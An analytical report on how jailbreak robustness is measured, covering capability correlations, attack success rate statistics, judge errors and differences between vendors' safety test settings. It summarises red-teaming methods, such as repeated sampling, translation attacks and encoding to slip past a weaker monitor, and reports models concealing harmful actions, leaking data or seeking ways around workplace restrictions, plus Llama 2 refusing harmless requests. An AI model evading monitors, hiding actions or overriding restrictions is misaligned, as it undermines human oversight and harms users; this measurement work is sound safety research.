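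The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success. They were also harder to jailbreak. Across 25 of the 29 models, the target's MMLU-Pro score accounted for most of the variation in its vulnerability (R² = 0.83). That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91, so the more capable model would be the more robust one in about 86% of pairs.

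What seems to matter is the gap between the attacker's capability and the target's. If *a* and *t* are their MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap δ and fit

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\delta+b,\qquad \delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference in percentage points means more. The fitted values for the typical target are *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the formula's predictions for that attacker and for a stronger one.

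| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 62% | 88% | 3% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |

The third and last rows describe the same target, but a better attacker raises the success rate from 5% to 31%. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, whereas a GPQA score is more or less a fixed property of the model. If a developer tests its model with a weak automated attacker, the result will look good partly because the attacker is weak, and it will become outdated as better open models appear.

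This also affects how to interpret the R² of 0.83. All the leading closed models in the experiment were more capable than every attacker. The attackers' low success rates against them show that a weaker language model has trouble jailbreaking a stronger one, which is a narrower finding than "capable models are secure". Panfilov and colleagues also use the trend to forecast that human attackers will become less effective, treating a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. That assumption is bold because people learn and reuse tricks that worked on earlier tasks, as the researchers point out. In the 2025 contest, people broke every model they were given.

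The four models missing from the fit are a bigger problem for anyone comparing vendors. These early Llama models from Meta (three sizes of Llama 2 and the small Llama 3) all resisted attacks much better than their capability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models follow the same trend as other vendors' models.

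Leaving out the four models makes sense for measuring how much capability matters when developers put similar effort into safety. But a buyer comparing two companies can't assume similar effort, and these four show how far a developer can move a model away from the trend. Panfilov and colleagues are cautious about comparing model families, and they fit separate curves for each.

### An apparent contradiction with the earlier study

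Judging by the printed signs, Ren and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to succeed more often on more capable models. They converted attack success rates into failure rates, which had correlations of −28% to −43% with capability. Panfilov and colleagues seem to reverse this finding when they credit Ren and colleagues with a negative correlation between attack success and capability, and describe their own result as consistent with it.

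Panfilov and colleagues measured successful attacks and also found a negative correlation, so in their data attacks succeeded less often on more capable models. The two results therefore describe opposite tendencies, even though both correlations are negative. Panfilov and colleagues appear to have overlooked the conversion.

The correlation of −79% among base models fits this reading, because a more capable model without refusal training mainly gives an attacker more usable material.

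The choice of models may partly explain why the two results conflict. Ren and colleagues included Llama 2 7B, one of the four models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their fit. It scores below average on capability, but its refusals are unusually firm. A few models like that can make more capable models appear less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Size with and without safety training

Comparing models from different developers always mixes the effects of capability with the effects of everything else the developers did differently. One way to avoid this is to compare models of different sizes from the same family, since the larger models in a family are generally more capable.

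Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models of different sizes from two families, Pythia (from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (from 0.5 to 14 billion). In most of their tests, they trained the models to classify text, for example to label emails as spam or film reviews as positive, rather than giving them harmful requests. They then added short strings of characters that an algorithm had chosen to cause mistakes. They counted only the examples that a model had got right before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary errors wouldn't look like successful attacks.

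Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 models were also inconsistent across tasks.

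Howe and colleagues got a different result when they attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests. These versions have had safety training, and each larger model was more robust. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. They saw this effect when they trained their text-sorting models to withstand attacks. If they are right, capability makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it. This would explain why Opus is more robust than Haiku, which comes from the same developer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is less robust than either.

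Results are similar for models small enough to run on a phone. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters, from 15 families, using 12 attack methods and 70 harmful questions. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 36 models, and 22 models answered more than half of the harmful questions without any jailbreak. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3 models did relatively well.

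Wang, He and colleagues found that training details affected robustness more than model size did. More training text helped against simple attacks but not against advanced ones. In most cases, models that had learned only from example answers were 10 to 40% more robust than related models that were also trained on people's preferences between answers. This extra training could therefore make a model more pleasant to use but easier to jailbreak, without changing its size.

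### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies whose correlations can be compared. For each study, a negative number means attacks succeeded less often on more capable or larger models.

| Study | Models compared | Attack | Measure of capability | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Up to 19 | Replayed human attacks | GPQA | About −0.31 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | Live human attackers | GPQA Diamond | −0.31 |
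| Niloy and Rahaman | 7 | Fixed prompts | Size | −0.64 |
| Panfilov and colleagues | 25 of 29 | Language models that adapt | MMLU-Pro | About −0.91 |

**The range of scores.** A correlation shrinks when the models being compared are similar to one another. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Height predicts success at basketball across the whole population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If the correlation across a wide range of models is *r*, and a narrower group has only a fraction *u* of the original spread in capability, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

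$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}},$$

provided that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ran from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Starting from their −0.91, a group with half the spread would show −0.74. To get down to the −0.31 of the contests, the spread would have to fall to about 15%.

The narrow range of capability among the tested models probably explains some of the difference between the studies, but not most of it, because the contests covered a wider range. The 2025 field included modest models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Cohere's Command-R as well as o3.

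Benchmark scores are probably little help in comparing the newest models' resistance to jailbreaks, because the scores are so close together. The GPQA Diamond scores in Buntz's launch-day table span only seven percentage points, and much of that spread could be noise, since the choice of questions alone gives a score near 90% a standard error of about two points. In the formula that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, raising a target model's MMLU-Pro score from 85% to 88% lowered the predicted attack success rate from 5% to 3%. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most robust.

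Differences between developers can hide or even reverse the relation between benchmark scores and jailbreak resistance. Suppose developer A's two models score 75% and 85% on GPQA, and attacks on them succeed 2% and 1% of the time. Developer B's models score 85% and 95%, and attacks on them succeed 9% and 8% of the time. Within each company, the more capable model is safer. Across all four models, however, the correlation between score and attack success is +0.6, so capability appears to make models less safe. This happens only because B did less to defend its models against attacks. With 13 models from nine developers, as in the 2026 contest, nobody can properly separate the effect of capability from that of the developer.

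The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a single model. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for one category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. The model's GPQA score is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes the gap to the developer's deliberate work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute likewise concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them.

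Reasoning modes allow another comparison within a single developer. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers usually raises its benchmark scores a good deal. In the 2025 contest data, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. These effects are small compared with the differences between developers.

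Newer models usually score higher on benchmarks, and they also come out after their developers have seen more attacks. In the same replays, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is the more capable model, but Google could also have improved its training against prompt injection between the two releases. These figures don't show which explanation is right. The early Llama models show that newer models aren't always more robust.

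Automated attackers in the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues were mostly weaker than the best targets, and each had at most 25 attempts per request. The human contestants had money at stake and could watch what worked and build on it for weeks. A more capable target probably wouldn't have the same advantage against both. In both contests, attacks that broke the most robust models also tended to work on the others, so one inventive person could break many models.

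More capability can even help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute describes a case in which a weaker model monitors the conversation. An attacker can get past the monitor by using a language or encoding that only the main model can read. Upgrading the main model without upgrading the monitor makes this easier.

**Models too weak to do harm.** For a jailbreak to be useful, the model has to comply and its answer has to be worth something:

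$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{complies})\times P(\text{usable}\mid\text{complies}).$$

More capable models may comply with jailbreak attempts less often, but when they do comply, their answers are more often usable. A weak model might comply 90% of the time but give usable answers in only 20% of those cases, while the figures might be 60% and 80% for a middling model and 20% and 95% for a strong one. Jailbreaks would then succeed 18%, 48% and 19% of the time, making the middling model the most dangerous. The linear correlation between capability and jailbreak success across the three would be close to zero, even though capability matters a great deal. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, which found that strong models refuse more consistently and weak ones often fail to produce anything harmful.

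How much this distorts a study depends on how the judge defines a successful attack. Wang, He and colleagues found that some small models, such as those in the TinyLlama family, answered jailbreaks with repetitive harmful sentences. If the judge considers only whether the text is harmful, these answers count as successful attacks and weak models look unsafe. The same models look safe if the judge considers whether the text would help anyone, because the answers then count as failed attacks.

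### What this means for MMLU and HumanEval

Most of the evidence from the contests concerns GPQA. The evidence on MMLU is indirect and comes from Ren and colleagues' capabilities score and Panfilov and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results.

There is hardly any evidence on whether HumanEval scores predict resistance to jailbreaks. HumanEval wasn't among Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks, neither contest compared it with attack success, and Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Since capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, HumanEval scores probably have some relation to attack success too. The benchmarks in the 2024 study had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and GPQA's correlation with attack success in the contests was −0.31. If coding skill is linked to robustness only through general ability,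 multiplying these two figures gives a rough estimate of about −0.2 for HumanEval's correlation with attack success. Detecting a correlation that small would take around 190 independent models, far more than any of these studies tested.

HumanEval would be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance even if the relation were stronger, because leading models score close to the maximum and a two-point lead is only about three problems.

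## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Capability benchmarks are a weak guide to jailbreak resistance, so a buyer will want to compare the attack success rates themselves. But a model with a published rate of 10% can be safer than one with a rate of 1%, because the two testers may have counted different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when such a comparison is meaningful.

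### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that people who test language models often compare figures that measure different things. They explain the mistake using clinical trials. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial, and doctors use them to estimate the chance that a future patient will survive. No doctor would compare two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, however many patients took part.

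An ASR is also an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on a distribution *D* of harmful goals that an attacker might have, on the criteria *s* for what counts as success, and on the conditions *C* of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and how the model is set up. If *P* is a request drawn from *D* and *R* is the response that the attacker gets under conditions *C*, the probability is

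$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim D}\big[s(R,P)=1\;\big|\;C\big].$$

Changing *D*, *s* or *C* changes α even if the model stays the same. Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. The ASR is the share of these requests for which the judge reports a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The probabilities that the ASRs estimate must be comparable, so that a difference between them would be evidence about which model is safer, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability. A larger sample can't make up for failing either requirement. For example, a test that counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe could be extremely precise, but it would not measure safety.

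Two attack success rates can be compared only if the tests behind them measure the same thing. Even the same test fails to do this if one developer trained its model on the test's prompts. The tests also do not always have to be identical. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts.

The term "attack success rate" is misleading, because many studies count the goals an attacker achieved rather than the attacks that worked. Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreak templates, and each works on a different tenth of the requests. The attacker succeeds on 100% of requests if allowed to try all ten templates on each, but the best single template succeeds on only 10%. Researchers have published both kinds of figure as the "Top-1" attack success rate.

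### Several attempts at the same request

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in }k\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 1%, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt, 9.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Suppose vendor A reports that 1% of attempts succeed, while vendor B reports that attackers succeeded on 10% of requests within 15 attempts. If each attempt against B succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, then 0.10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>, which gives *p* ≈ 0.7%.

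| Attempts allowed | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1%** | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 15 | 14% | **10%** |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |

The published figures are in bold. B's model is safer in every row, although its published figure is ten times larger.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested two ways of attacking the chat model Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues' own method kept the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its attack success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for a rival method that adds a computer-optimised string to the request. But they generated only one response per request for the rival method, and 392 for their own (eight under each of 49 settings), from which they submitted the most promising one to the judge. Even if each response had only a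 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

To separate the effects of the settings and the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. When they counted single responses, the ASR stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures (the temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). When they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they also moved many others from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per attempt adds up over 49 attempts. The 89% and the 31% therefore don't show which method is better. A fairer test would also have given the rival method 392 attempts.

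Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, and the best reached a success rate of 88% on Llama 2 7B in about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% by sending each of the same requests 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

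Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. When they sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests once each, without a jailbreak, none succeeded, so a developer could truthfully have reported a 0% success rate. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand gave 42%.

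### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than it predicts. If some requests are more likely to succeed than others, the attacker will do worse than it predicts, sometimes much worse. The table shows three ways vendor A's 1% success rate per attempt could arise.

| Where the 1% comes from | Broken within 15 attempts | Broken within 100 attempts |
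|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 14% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 7.9% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

In the last two rows, vendor A's attack success rate within 15 attempts is lower than B's 10%. The earlier conclusion that B is safer therefore holds only if A's weakness is spread fairly evenly over the requests, and readers can't determine that from the published 1%. Putting an average success rate into the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts whenever requests differ in difficulty, because each extra attempt adds less for the requests that are easy to break.

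The prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran shows roughly how large this error can be. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario, and 0.5% of the attempts succeeded. The formula predicts that they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios at least once, but they broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. The prediction is rough because contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly, but such a large gap suggests that a few scenarios were much easier than the rest.

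Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *a* and *b* are the two parameters of that distribution, the share of requests broken within *N* attempts is approximately

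$$\text{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number *a* describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. When *a* is small there are many of them, and they hold out for a long time.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and used a version of this formula to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, was off by 12 points. If all 100 attempts at a request failed, the simpler method treats its chance of success as zero, although each attempt may have a one in 500 chance of succeeding.

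Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often on the first attempt than using a model trained to write attacks. The random changes had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The safety ranking of two models could also reverse if one is very vulnerable on a few requests and the other is slightly vulnerable on all of them, and a single attempt per request can't distinguish these two patterns.

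### Several rates from one competition

Two testers can report different attack success rates for the same model even if they start from the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published three different success rates for the models in their competition.

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
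| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% | 100% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, tied |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 2.5% | 45% | Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53% |

The transferred attacks are the successful ones that the organisers replayed against every model. Opus is the most robust model in every row, but the order at the bottom of the ranking depends on the measure. Gemini is the worst model by a wide margin when measured by attempts. When measured by scenarios, it shares last place with DeepSeek, which faced only 29 scenarios because it can't process images. On transferred attacks, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) do worse than Gemini.

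The gap between Gemini and Opus changes too, from 17-fold by attempts to less than threefold by scenarios.

The share of successful attempts reflects how much work an attacker has to do, but it also depends on the attacker's skill, since beginners' failed attempts lower it. The share of broken scenarios is more relevant to a buyer concerned about a determined attacker. However, it can only rise with more attempts, and Gemini received about 19,600 while Opus received 12,000. It also can't distinguish between models that have all reached 100%.

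The replays measure resistance to known attacks, so the results depend on where those attacks came from. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so 344 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus. They also replayed each attack against the model it had first beaten, so a model that failed often in the competition faced more attacks designed for it. Most of the attacks had first succeeded against weaker models, and such attacks rarely worked on the strongest ones. Using only the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus would have made every other model look much worse, since those attacks worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time.

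The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Successes therefore made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

The success criteria matter just as much. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model both carried out the harmful action and concealed it. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment check. Opus did so in about 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those passed. If concealment weren't required, Gemini's success rate would be about eight times that of Opus, not 17 times.

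The large number of attempts also makes these rates look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on tool-calling agents. The interval is this narrow because it was calculated as if every attempt were independent, but about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity and reused what worked. With other contestants or scenarios, the rate could easily have fallen outside this interval.

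### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has been treated as correct. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose attacks really succeed with probability α. The judge recognises a share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly reports success for a share of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up α of the responses and failures the remaining 1 − α, so the ASR that the judge reports is, on average,

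$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, for which half of all attacks really succeed. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On model A's responses its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, while on model B's they are 0.90 and 0.30. The reported rates are

$$0.76(0.5)+0.16(0.5)=46\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90(0.5)+0.30(0.5)=60\%.$$

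B appears 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on B's responses. Reporting the judge's accuracy for both models would not reveal the problem.

In practice, judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as a harmful answer but rarely made this error with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

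The choice of judge can drastically change an attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases. It was 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model scored whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. However, of the three models tested, the same one was the most vulnerable under all three judges the researchers used, so changing the judge doesn't always change how models rank.

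Better judges exist, but even a good one can be inadequate for a very robust model. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human verdicts on the same responses. The best one agreed with people 92.3% of the time on the larger set and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. Suppose a judge with that false positive rate catches 90% of real successes and tests a model on which only 0.5% of attacks succeed. It would report

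$$0.90(0.005)+0.058(0.995)\approx 6.2\%,$$

and more than nine in ten of the reported successes would be false. The error would probably be smaller in a real test, because most responses from a robust model are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Still, two developers that report rates below 1% may differ mainly in their judges' mistakes.

High accuracy can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Mu's second set has 330 responses with no outright refusals, and people counted 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every response "failed" would therefore be 78% accurate. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, and Mu's figures imply that it labeled 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its overall ASR of 26% is close to the true 22% because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, which might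 not happen with another model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance by automated judges. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had marked as harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed with it on only 1,437. On a balanced selection from these responses, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They would do better in ordinary use, because the selection leaves out all the easy refusals that the first judge had already classified correctly. But attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep the one a judge scores highest will turn up these same difficult cases.

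Repeated attempts make false positives far more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and these errors are independent, it will mark at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every response is harmless. A tester who has checked the judge only on single responses won't notice this.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the earlier equation for α:

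$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. It dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Testers find the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. For the two equally safe models, the formula gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for B, which both equal the correct 50%.

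The correction works only if testers measure the error rates separately for each model. Applying A's error rates to B gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, so the false gap between the models grows from 14 points to 23. It grows because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is smaller for a worse judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem with shared error rates.

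### Harmful requests that break no rule

The requests in a test can also make an ASR misleading. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of five large providers. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with over 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out whether the models were really so unsafe.

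Many of the requests were harmless. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asked for tips on using adult dating apps. No reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids answering either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. For two it clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something rather than asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban.

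Comparisons between topics have the same weakness. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech, its safeguards against adult content may be weaker, or the requests for it may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

Harmless requests in a test can also reverse a comparison between two models, because answering one counts as a successful attack, which penalises the model that needlessly refuses fewer of them. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. Model A answers all 30 and 5 of the 70 harmful ones, so its ASR is 35%. Model B answers only 10 of the harmless requests but 15 of the harmful ones, so its ASR is 25%. B has the lower ASR even though it answered three times as many harmful requests as A.

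## How do test settings differ between vendors' reports?

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the judge and the conditions of the attack, and each developer chooses its own. The choices include where the prompts come from, how many attempts an attacker gets, which instructions the model receives first and how long it may reason. These settings often differ even between two tests in the same report. The table lists some of the safety tests from four developers' recent reports.

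| Test | Requests or attacks | What the figure measures | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, challenging prompts | Conversations modelled on difficult real ones | Share handled safely | GPT-6 Astra without outer safeguards |
| OpenAI, static jailbreaks | Fixed prompts on biology, violence and hacking, written by attacker models | Share refused | GPT-6 Astra without production safeguards |
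| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Automated attackers that adapt to each answer | Whether the model stays safe in all *n* attempts | GPT-6 Astra without production safeguards |
| OpenAI, prompt injection (Gray Swan) | 1,810 selected attacks | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards |
| Anthropic, harmful requests | Single requests and longer conversations | Whether the responses are acceptable | Mythos 5.1, and also claude.ai with its system prompt |
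| Anthropic, influence campaigns | A campaign aimed at simulated people | How well the model runs the campaign | Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 |
| Google, prompt injection | A fixed benchmark | Share of attacks that succeed | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |
| SpaceXAI, biosecurity (LatchBio) | Harmful and routine biology tasks | Share of harmful tasks refused and of routine tasks completed | Grok 4.6 |

Google's and OpenAI's prompt-injection results aren't directly comparable, although their tests look the most alike. Google reports 0.7% for Argon and zero for Carbon. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra, but this is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, so the higher figure doesn't show that Astra is the weaker model. xAI reports its figure for Grok 4.20 as a fraction rather than a percentage, so 0.33 means 33%, which is higher than Argon's 0.7%.

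The tested model may also differ from the released one. Anthropic says it tests final versions unless it specifies otherwise, but outside evaluators get various earlier ones. According to thezvi, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. METR's results may therefore overstate the released model's research ability, which is safer than understating it when testing for dangerous capabilities. In a refusal test, using an early version could make the released model look either safer or less safe than it is.

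### Which prompts, and how many

The choice of prompts can change a failure rate by far more than the usual difference between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two estimates of how often GPT-5.6 Sol produces disallowed sexual content. Sol failed on 5.2% of prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI also took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and had Sol rewrite the last reply, and about 0.07% of those replies broke the rules. A developer that tested only ordinary conversations could truthfully report only the lower rate.

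Developers' results on the same public test set may not be comparable, because developers adapt the tests. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, but removed every example that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. It then scored the answers with graders based on its own policies. Suppose the original test has 1,000 prompts, the developer removes 800 that no model fails, and a model fails 20 of the remaining 200. The model scores 90% on the filtered test but would score 98% on the full one. A rival model that behaved identically but was tested on all 1,000 prompts would appear to fail a fifth as often.

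Small test sets also make differences between scores hard to interpret. On OpenAI's test of graphic violence ("gore"), GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708. All seven scores published for this category correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 65, so the set probably contains 65 prompts. If so, GPT-5.5 handled 52 properly and Sol handled 46. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around Sol's score runs from about 60% to 82%, which includes GPT-5.5's score, so the difference may be due to chance. The smallest model in the series, GPT-5.6 Luna, handled only 38 properly, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

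Such a small set can strongly affect an average over categories. Across the eight categories in the same table, the plain averages for GPT-5.5 and Sol are almost equal, at 93.1% and 93.0%. Without gore, Sol leads GPT-5.5, 96.2% to 95.0%.

Developers also divide harm into different categories. Anthropic's September card has separate sections on election integrity, political bias and disordered eating. OpenAI's card for Astra covers eating disorders in its tests for users under 18. Overall safety scores based on each company's own categories would therefore cover different subjects, with different weights.

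### Instructions and reasoning time

Chat products usually give the model a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both single ones and those spread over a conversation. A company that builds its own product on the model might use a different prompt and get different results.

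OpenAI gives figures for a similar effect. It put its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project software, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. It ran the test with and without a written policy on when the model must ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
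| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy changes the older models' rates much more than Astra's. Sol's rate is five and a half times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. Luna and Sol also swap ranks, although the differences between them may be noise. Users get the policy by default, so the right-hand column is closer to their experience. If one vendor tested with such a policy and another without one, readers could mistake the effect of a few paragraphs of instructions for a difference between models.

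A single score also may not show the model's *reasoning effort*, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. OpenAI reports many of Astra's misbehaviour rates at maximum effort. In one test, a warning blocked the model in a simulated workplace, and the model passed if it respected the restriction. At maximum effort, Astra looked for a way around the warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, Sol. On factual errors, OpenAI found Astra's advantage over Sol especially large at very low effort. How much better Astra looks than Sol therefore depends on the effort level.

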